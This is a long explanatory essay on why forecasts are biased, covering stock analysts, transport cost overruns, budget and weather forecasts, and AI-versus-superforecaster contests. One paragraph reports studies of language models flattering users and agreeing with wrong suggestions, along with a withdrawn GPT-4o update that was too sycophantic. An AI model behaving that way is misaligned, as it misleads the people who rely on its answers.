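In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000 to see who moved to more or less prestigious firms. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were usually more optimistic than their peers were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy did less to protect analysts from moving down if they covered companies their employer had underwritten. It also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

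Analysts may also want to please the managers of the companies they cover. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts were more accurate overall and less likely to be fired if they started out too optimistic and became too pessimistic just before the results came out. Managers like this sequence because the company can then beat the final forecast. Ke and Yu think the managers rewarded these analysts with better information. If so, the slant may have made the forecasts more accurate.

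### Getting a plan approved

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when the authorities decided to build. After adjustment for inflation, 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, with averages of 20% for roads, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 45% for railways.

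Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost. They also found that estimates hadn't improved over 70 years, and doubt that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for so long. They conclude that planners and promoters probably lied to get projects started, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it conclusively. The most direct evidence they cite is a small set of interviews by Martin Wachs, in which people who worked on American public transport said they'd had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

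The argument from learning has two problems. A planner may wait ten years to see a project's final cost, and may see only a few large projects finished in a career. Overruns can also appear without any lies, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013. Suppose ten railways will each cost $100 million, and honest but imprecise planners estimate five at $80 million and five at $120 million. If the government builds only the five with the lower estimates, each will cost 25% more than estimated.

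Governments also have a reason to forecast their own budgets optimistically, because it makes tax cuts and new spending look affordable. The economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official forecasts in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, especially in booms (*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, 2011). The NBER's summary of his paper, *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), gives the average error as 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

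Rules against large deficits seem to make official forecasts even more optimistic. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of those that broke the limit kept forecasting that they would soon be back under it, until the crisis of 2010 or later. Sincere optimism doesn't easily explain why a legal limit would have this effect, though it could explain why forecasts are rosier in booms.

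### Herding and standing out

Forecasters who want to be noticed may avoid the most likely answer because too many others have chosen it. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modelled this in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). Suppose ten economists all believe that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. Those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally.

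If all ten economists forecast 2% growth, each can expect 5% of the publicity, because there is a 50% chance that they are right and they would split the publicity ten ways. An economist who switches to 1% can expect 20%, because there is a 20% chance that she is right and she would get all the publicity. Once five economists forecast 2%, three forecast 3% and two forecast 1%, each can expect 10%, and nobody gains from switching. The economists then publish different forecasts even though they hold the same beliefs. Their average forecast is still 2.1%, which is the growth rate they all expect on average.

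Laster and colleagues compared this theory with twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly made predictions far from the average. Those in industries where publicity was most valuable tended to differ from it most.

Inexperienced stock analysts have a career incentive to keep their forecasts close to the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that they were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate. Staying close to the consensus hides what these analysts know and makes the average forecast less informative.

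Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) how incentives can push forecasts away from the consensus or towards it. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, forecasters exaggerate how much they differ from one another. If clients judge how well informed a forecaster is and take the forecasts at face value, the forecaster benefits from moving towards what everyone already expects, because an unusual forecast is more likely to look like a mistake.

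### Why television forecasts too much rain

Weather forecasters have a reason to overstate the chance of rain, because viewers complain more about an unexpected shower than about a forecast one that never arrives. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. One of the channel's scientists told him that unbiased forecasts would probably get it into trouble. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim checked the channel's forecasts for 42 places in 2004–2006 and also found a bias towards rain, especially in the warmer months. However, its forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated when they gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%.

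Suppose a forecaster wants to minimise squared errors but counts each error w times as heavily when it rains. The best forecast then multiplies the odds of rain by w:

stated odds = w × true odds

A forecaster who minds unexpected rain 4.75 times as much as unexpected sunshine does best to say 20% when the true chance of rain is 5%. This raises the stated odds of rain from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. Saying 20% instead of 5% adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score.

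Viewers would be better off if broadcasters gave the true chance of rain and separately advised taking an umbrella. Rain causes different problems for a builder about to pour concrete than for someone planning a picnic, and the builder can't easily work out how much the broadcaster has added to the true chance.

### Machine forecasts as a yardstick

A machine forecast can help measure bias in human forecasts before the outcome is known. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) presents such a forecast for American companies' earnings per share from 1986 to 2019.

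The researchers used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups through a series of tests, such as whether last year's earnings were above a certain level, and forecasts the group's average past result. This forest had 2,000 trees, each with up to seven tests in a row and trained on a random 1% of the data. The inputs included past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the economy and the analysts' own forecasts. As they moved forward in time, the researchers retrained the forest on the latest one or two years of data.

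These are the average results in dollars per share, along with the mean squared errors:

| Forecast horizon | Actual earnings | Analysts | Machine | Analysts' squared error | Machine's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Three quarters | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 1.39 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

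Analysts' two-year forecasts were 38 cents too high on average, or about 28%. Subtracting 38 cents from each forecast would have lowered their squared error to 1.86, slightly lower than the machine's. Nobody could have known the exact correction in advance, but this suggests that the machine's advantage at two years came mostly from correcting the analysts' upward bias. The analysts' forecasts were also the machine's most important input.

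van Binsbergen and colleagues reported that the bias predicted share prices. Shares in the fifth of companies that analysts overrated most, by the machine's standard, returned −0.14% a month, compared with 1.32% for the fifth at the other end. Companies also issued more shares when analysts were too optimistic about them, as if managers knew the price was too high.

The result for share prices has not held up. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced it to look-ahead bias, a form of leakage, and found that the trading profits disappeared when they removed that bias. They also found that linear models, which are weighted sums, forecast earnings just as accurately. The 38-cent error doesn't depend on the machine, because it is the difference between analysts' forecasts and actual earnings. But the finding about share issues relied on the machine's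 estimates of bias, so it needs checking too.

*Expectations Matter* found that 80% of the machine forecasts it tested failed to beat analysts. The best one beat them by correcting predictable errors in their forecasts.

A good forecasting model can also look biased. Developers usually limit how closely a model can fit past data so that it doesn't learn chance patterns, a practice called regularization. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) shows that even a rational forecaster who regularizes will fail standard tests for bias. Its machine forecasts showed almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead. An average error near zero doesn't rule out overreaction, because overreactions to good and bad news can cancel out.

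### Telling interest from optimism

Even a perfect benchmark can't show why analysts are too optimistic, and van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on the cause. Analysts might want to please their employers, or they might sincerely overestimate earnings. Some might also withhold bad news. If three analysts honestly expect earnings of $0.80, $1.00 and $1.20, and the one with the lowest forecast doesn't publish it, the average rises from $1.00 to $1.10 even though nobody has exaggerated.

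A better test compares the same people's forecasts when they have something to gain and when they don't. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* did this with analysts who cover banks, some of which might later hire them. Their first forecasts of the year for possible future employers were relatively optimistic, and their last were relatively pessimistic. They didn't show this pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them.

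A low final forecast helps a bank because it is easier to beat, which could explain why analysts become pessimistic about banks they want to join just before the results. Sincere admiration for those banks could explain the analysts' earlier optimism, but it's much harder to see how it would explain the later pessimism. Analysts whose forecasts for possible employers were more biased were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

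### Whose interests does a machine serve?

A model's owners choose what it predicts, and they have bonuses and careers to protect even though the model does not. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software accurately predicted patients' future medical costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as less in need. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers may have meant no harm and chosen costs because they are easier to measure than sickness.

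A model's owners also choose its training data. A model trained on the final costs of railways will correct the planners' bias, while one trained on the planners' original estimates will reproduce it.

Owners can also choose which forecasts to publish. Suppose a consultant builds five cost models for an owner, each right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20%. If the owner publishes only the lowest of the five estimates, the published figure will be about 23% too low on average. A project that costs $100 million would be published at about $77 million and run 30% over that estimate, close to the average overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Companies that sell AI forecasts have a similar reason to publicise their best results.

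Language models' answers can also be biased towards what the user wants to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants tended to agree with users, and that accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. People also tended to prefer answers that matched their views, so training on their ratings can reward agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

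These tests didn't involve forecasts, and newer models may behave differently. But if a manager tells a model she is excited about her new product and then asks how likely the product is to succeed, she may get a higher number than a rival would. She can check by asking again in neutral words.

Some models have also leaned towards "yes" when the user had no obvious preference. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions. The models' average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the outcomes were split almost evenly. The test was small, and the models are now old. Developers can check newer ones by asking about each event and its opposite, as Yuan and colleagues did. If a model's two answers add up to more than 100% on average, it leans towards "yes". This error resembles wishful thinking more than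 self-interest, since it doesn't clearly benefit anyone.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, argues that people use predictions to shape the future, and that the only certain way to predict someone's movements is to control them. Harford adds that accurate forecasts from systems owned by the world's most powerful companies are not entirely reassuring.

Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate and a 20% chance at a higher one. A bank's model puts the risk at 20%, so the bank charges the higher rate, and 20% of such borrowers default. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the bank has caused half of the defaults. A human loan officer could make the same mistake, but if many banks use the same model, the borrower can't get a second opinion.

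### Making accuracy pay

Scoring can reduce human slant without replacing the forecaster. Suppose an employer's bonus rises by b as the stated probability q goes from 0 to 1, while a fine equals s times the Brier score. If the true chance is p, the forecaster does best by choosing

q = p + b ÷ (2s)

With a bonus of $10 per percentage point (b = $1,000) and s = $5,000, the forecast will be ten percentage points too high. Doubling the fine reduces the slant to five points. So a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster has nothing else to gain, but a large enough penalty can make the slant small. A public record can also reduce the slant if clients avoid forecasters with poor scores.

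Governments can also assign forecasts to people with no stake in them. In 2000, Chile asked independent panels of experts to estimate the long-run trends behind its budget. Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts have not been too optimistic since then, even in booms. This evidence comes from only one country, but it suggests that human experts can avoid the bias without automated prediction.

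Forecasting tournaments may also weaken the influence of political loyalties. Harford mentions research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in a tournament tended to reduce political polarisation, perhaps because forecasting well requires an open mind.

A very simple formula can correct much of the bias in construction cost estimates. In 2004, guidance for Britain's Department for Transport recommended adding 40% to early estimates for railways to give an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% to reduce the risk of an overrun to 20%. Planners who expect the addition could respond by submitting even lower estimates, so someone has to keep comparing the estimates with final costs.

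Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and suggest financial, professional or even criminal penalties for estimates that are consistently or foreseeably wrong. Such penalties would have to cover errors in both directions, because planners punished only for underestimating costs would have the same reason to overestimate them as television forecasters have to overestimate rain.

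## Do AI forecasters beat the best humans in live contests?

AI systems tested on past events may have access to the answers, so the best evidence on AI forecasters comes from contests about events that haven't happened yet. Three of these contests include many of the best human forecasters. At the end of 2026, the top AI systems were doing about as well as the top people in all three.

| Contest | Human opponents | Questions | Latest result |
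|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, in July 2024 | 500 every two weeks | No significant difference (July 2026) |
| FutureEval | Ten Metaculus Pros | 99 in spring 2026 | Pros ahead by a tiny margin that could easily be chance (summer 2026) |
| Metaculus Cup | Anyone who enters | About 50 a season | First win by an AI (summer 2026) |

### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

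Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute sends AI entrants 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average month of the past year. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and base rates.

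In the July 2024 round of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions given to language models. The superforecasters' median forecast clearly beat the best of the 17 models, which did about as well as the public's median.

Because the machines now answer different questions, the institute adjusts all the scores for difficulty. For a market question,

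adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

where the price is the one on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose an event happens after the market put its chance at 60% and a forecaster put it at 70%. The forecaster scores 0.09 and the market 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. Negative scores mean beating the market, and anyone who submits the market price itself gets 0, however hard the question. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all the questions, so that the published results look like ordinary Brier scores.

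Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates how hard each one is from the scores of everyone who answered it, adjusting for their skill. Models that answered both old and new questions link the superforecasters of 2024 to the newest systems. GPT-4.5, for example, has no questions in common with the superforecasters, so it can be compared with them only through other models.

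In October 2025, the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench was 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). By March 2026 the gap was still 0.017, and Kučinskas and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in the spring of 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

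AI caught up sooner than that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then evaluates the reasoning behind those forecasts and gives the final answer.

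The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but their lead over Cassi had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for their leads over two xAI entries and one Google DeepMind entry were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi ranked above the superforecasters when only market questions were counted, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

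This does not prove that the machines are equally good, because imprecise scores can hide a real gap. The institute warned that its adjustment is becoming less reliable and that the results fit a tie better than an AI win. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

FutureEval is a more direct test because people and machines answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a round in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of them. To form a bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so no bot could get in through lucky answers to the questions used to compare the teams. It then combined each team's forecasts, using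 the median for yes-or-no questions.

The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last 90 minutes of that period, which gave them slightly fresher news, but they couldn't see what the Pros had said.

The score depends on the probabilities that the teams gave to whatever actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

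If the Pros say 80%, the bots say 70% and the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't happen, they score +41, because they gave "no" 30% and the Pros gave it only 20%. These are the average results, with figures for the summer from Wilson:

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
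| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The last interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. It means the Pros could truly have been more than six points better than the bots, or about six points worse. The small change between spring and summer could also be chance (p = 0.784).

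The improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance. Easier questions could have caused some of it, since two teams that are both nearly certain of the right answer will get similar scores. But two close results in a row make easier questions less likely to explain most of it.

Much of the progress seems to have come from the software around the models. Metaculus has its own simple bots, which search the news, run one short prompt five times and combine the answers. The best one placed second among 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th among 173 in spring 2026. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

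The Pros did better against the bots individually than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. This is likely because combining forecasts helps most when forecasters disagree. The Pros could see one another's forecasts, so taking their median probably improved their accuracy less than it improved the bots'.

The individual ranking adds up points, so it also rewards answering every question. According to Metaculus, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th in the spring comparison after answering only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score would have put it fifth.

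The Pros also did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, even though the average scores were almost equal. This can happen when one side is more confident. Suppose the Pros always give an event a 95% chance and the bots give it 90%. The Pros gain 5 points on the bots each time the event happens and lose 69 each time it doesn't. If it happens 93% of the time, the Pros do better on 93% of the questions, but the two average scores are about the same.

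Small teams of bots did better than the best bot alone, but adding many more bots made the team worse. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but much larger teams fell further behind. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Weak bots often run on similar models with similar prompts, so they probably share many mistakes, and when they outnumber the strong bots they pull the median towards those mistakes.

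### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup puts people and bots on one leaderboard, with about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. While the summer contest was still running, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published its standings as of 20 August:

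| Place | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel (person) | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (person) | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

Fifty questions are too few to separate strong forecasters reliably. As a rough guide, the score difference between the bot team and the Pro team in FutureEval's spring round had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much variation, two equally good entrants would finish about 100 points apart, on average, after 50 questions. On 20 August, the leader was only 40 points ahead of the runner-up and 128 ahead of fifth place.

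AI systems held five of the top ten places that day. If all ten were equally good, an AI system would win half the time. The victory is therefore good evidence that AI systems can compete with the best entrants, but weak evidence that they are better.

Simple bots have done much worse in the Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026. Most entrants answer only some of the questions, though, and the bot was in the bottom half of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them.

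De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. He had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but has since changed his mind. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a machine can do the analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels.

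### Are the 2024 superforecasters a fair opponent?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment also points out that the dataset questions were new to them in 2024, but developers now know the templates and data sources and can tune their systems to them.

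The published figures are also confusing because the human forecasts are old. On market questions, the superforecasters' Brier Index (higher is better) fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to harder questions entering the pool, which raised the average difficulty that the institute adds to everyone's score. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.017.

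With the added difficulty removed, the best AI score improved between April and August. In April, the leading system's index of 75.8 corresponded to an adjusted score about 0.002 worse than the market price. By August, Cassi's score was 0.022 better than the market price.

A more serious weakness is the small amount of human data. Market questions make up half of the overall score, but only 57 of those that the superforecasters answered have outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for their adjusted score on these questions runs from −0.035 to −0.002, which is about twice as wide as the overall gap between them and the best AI in March. Only new human forecasts can narrow that interval, however many more questions the AIs answer.

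The questions also differ in how long they took to settle. Cassi's entry dates from May 2026, so its scores in August could cover only events settled within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had two years to settle. The adjustment for market difficulty should remove some of this difference, but it can't show how Cassi would do on questions that take two years. Dominus did check whether a different mix of near-certain and uncertain questions had helped the superforecasters, and found that correcting for this barely changed their score.

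FutureEval avoids most of these problems. The Pros' forecasts are current, and the Pros answer the same questions as the bots and can talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". Six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the Pros had won the spring contest by 1.25 points. This small margin makes it harder to attribute ForecastBench's near-tie to its old human forecasts.

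### The best of many entries

When enough systems enter a contest, some will score well by luck. One respondent to the institute's survey wrote of the superforecasters' score that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 16% chance of scoring above them through luck. If their luck were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 97%. In practice the systems answer many of the same questions, so their luck is correlated and the chance is lower.

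Dominus looked for this effect among ForecastBench's 527 forecasters by comparing each one with the market price. Before correction for multiple tests, 437 were significantly worse than the price. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two would look significantly better by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that did.

Dominus argues that these two, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, deserve separate attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked first on many of the same questions.

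Luck of this kind is a less convincing explanation for the 17 entries that scored above the superforecasters on dataset questions, since so many are unlikely to have been lucky separately. But all 17 are compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, that score is too low, and every entry looks better by comparison.

### How much comes from the market price?

The market price that ForecastBench shows its entrants, and that GPT-4.5 nearly copied, is about ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus calculated what that information is worth, using results from August 2026:

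| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The simple models did little better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did better when they had it, but would have scored higher still by copying it exactly. About three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than the market price they were given.

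Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. It also notes that an AI system in a test on American interest-rate decisions relied heavily on market-based figures. One of Cassi's earlier entries was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment based on crowd forecasts. One anonymous system among the top 30 entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions.

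Copying the price on the source platform can't explain Cassi's score, though, because Cassi did better than even the latest price. It might have found a more accurate price for the same event on another platform, added insight of its own, or been lucky. The institute could learn more by running the top systems with and without access to any market, as it has done with its own simple models.

One of the superforecasters, who also saw the price, wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Because everyone saw the price, the contest results are less useful to a customer. A company may find no market on whether its supplier will go bankrupt, and a system that depends on market prices could then do much worse than its ranking suggests.

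The two sides also disagree about what market questions measure. Good Judgment cites two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Statistics help a lot with both. A machine that does well on such questions may still do poorly on the unfamiliar political crises that Good Judgment says its clients ask about.

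### What each side sells

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and companies. It says language models haven't equalled the superforecasters in its client work, but admits the sample is small. A finding that machines are just as accurate could make its main product harder to sell. It uses AI to write questions and reports, and always keeps people involved in client forecasts.

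Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen have the opposite interest, since a high place on a leaderboard advertises their systems. Metaculus has an interest in both sides because it hires out its Pros and runs contests for bots, which it says offer $175,000 a year in prizes. Money can't explain every strong bot, however, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten in FutureEval's spring round.

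The institute runs ForecastBench and gets more attention when the results are dramatic, but it publishes its data and code, which let Dominus recalculate the scores. Dominus notes that the institute had already disclosed every problem in the analysis, including the value of seeing market prices. The institute's July post listed the main caveats, although the headline said that AI had "likely reached parity".

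Good Judgment has proposed a new contest in which people and machines would regularly update their forecasts in public, on questions from real decision-makers and over different lengths of time. The contest would have to be large to show which group forecasts better. If scores varied as much as they did in FutureEval's spring round, it would need about 1,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, or about 17 seasons at 99 questions each.

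## Where do human experts still forecast better?

In forecasting contests, people and machines mostly work from the same public information. Experts should have a better chance of beating a machine in their own jobs, where they may have information the machine lacks or face a case unlike any in its training data.

### The broken leg

In Recht's retelling of Meehl's broken-leg example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A colleague who knows he has broken his leg should forecast close to 0%. A formula can't easily allow for such facts, because each one is too rare for past cases to show how much it matters. An AI forecaster with a search engine can find such facts if they are in the news, but not if only a colleague knows them.

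Most of the clinicians in Grove's meta-analysis had information that the formula lacked, yet they rarely beat it. One likely reason is that people also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions like the broken leg. Suppose the colleague says 0% whenever he thinks something will keep the professor at home, and he is right 40% of the time. On the other 60% of those Fridays the usual 90% applies, so the professor goes to the cinema on 54% of all the Fridays when the colleague says 0%. That is closer to the table's 90% than to the colleague's 0%, so the table does better.

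If the machine's forecast is m, the person's is h and the true frequency is f, overriding the machine changes the expected Brier score by

(h − f)² − (m − f)²

This is an improvement only when f is closer to h than to m, so the colleague must be right more than half the time. If he lowered his forecast only to 45%, he would need to be right just over a quarter of the time.

Meehl advised treating the claim that "this one is different" like any other forecast and counting how often it is correct.

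### When planners change the sales forecast

Every month, companies use software to predict each product's sales from its past sales, and a planner can change the forecast, perhaps because of a coming promotion that isn't in the data. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The planners' changes improved average accuracy at the three manufacturers. Large changes helped more than small ones, and lowering a forecast helped more often than raising it.

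The figures come from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and "small" means smaller than the median change of that kind.

| Change | Average error before | Average error after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
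| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 77% | 82% |

Large changes probably did better than small ones because planners need good information before they risk a large one. Fildes and Goodwin suggest in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) that planners made many of the small changes just to show they were doing their job. They attribute the poor results of upward changes to optimism, since planners overrate promotions and their colleagues in sales encourage their optimism.

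The error measure exaggerates the difference, though. A forecast of 100 sales counts as a 100% error if actual sales are 50, while a forecast of 50 counts as only a 50% error if actual sales are 100. Median errors are less sensitive to this. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, and downward adjustments reduced it from 20.7% to 15.7%. So upward adjustments helped somewhat in typical cases, but a minority of large errors outweighed that benefit in the average.

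Across all the manufacturers' changes, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. Cancelling every upward change would have raised that gain to about 9.3 points. (Fildes and Goodwin say "over 20", but this appears to be the gain on the downward changes alone.)

The retailer's results look worse than they were because its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the busiest weeks, which is more than the most likely sales. They were guarding against the more embarrassing mistake, as television forecasters do when they overstate the chance of rain.

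The food manufacturer's planners changed 91% of the forecasts, far more than rare events could justify. Fildes and Goodwin think people find a story for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. They borrow an example from Taleb. On the day news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture in December 2003, US government bond prices rose and then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason both times.

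Better software hasn't solved this problem. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales at a large European retailer. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, planners' changes to the forecasts did not improve accuracy on average, and the planners were again too optimistic. Planners may also judge AI more harshly than older software. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers reacted more strongly to errors when they came from an AI system.

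But companies also care about profit. In a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecasts used by the stock-ordering software. A few well-chosen changes to the forecasts for expensive or fast-selling parts could raise profits even if the average change didn't improve accuracy.

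### What stock analysts know about companies

Stock analysts question managers and follow an industry for years, so they may know things about a company that no database contains. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" to test how much this knowledge helps in forecasting. It forecast share prices 12 months ahead from company filings and from data on the company, its industry and the economy, using no analysts' forecasts.

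In the study's 2024 published version, the AI was closer to the actual price than the human analyst in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018, according to a summary by Alpha Architect. This overall result means less than it seems to, because the researchers say they kept improving the model until they were confident it beat the analysts. The companies on which the analysts did best are more informative.

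The analysts did relatively well on small companies with rarely traded shares, and on companies whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents and brands. They also did relatively well when a company was at risk of bankruptcy or its competitors were changing quickly. The AI did best when there was a lot of public information. This pattern is consistent with the analysts' advantage coming from unrecorded knowledge. However, companies close to bankruptcy are also unusual, so the AI may have had too few similar cases to learn from. The AI also used older methods than today's language models, which might extract more information from the same filings.

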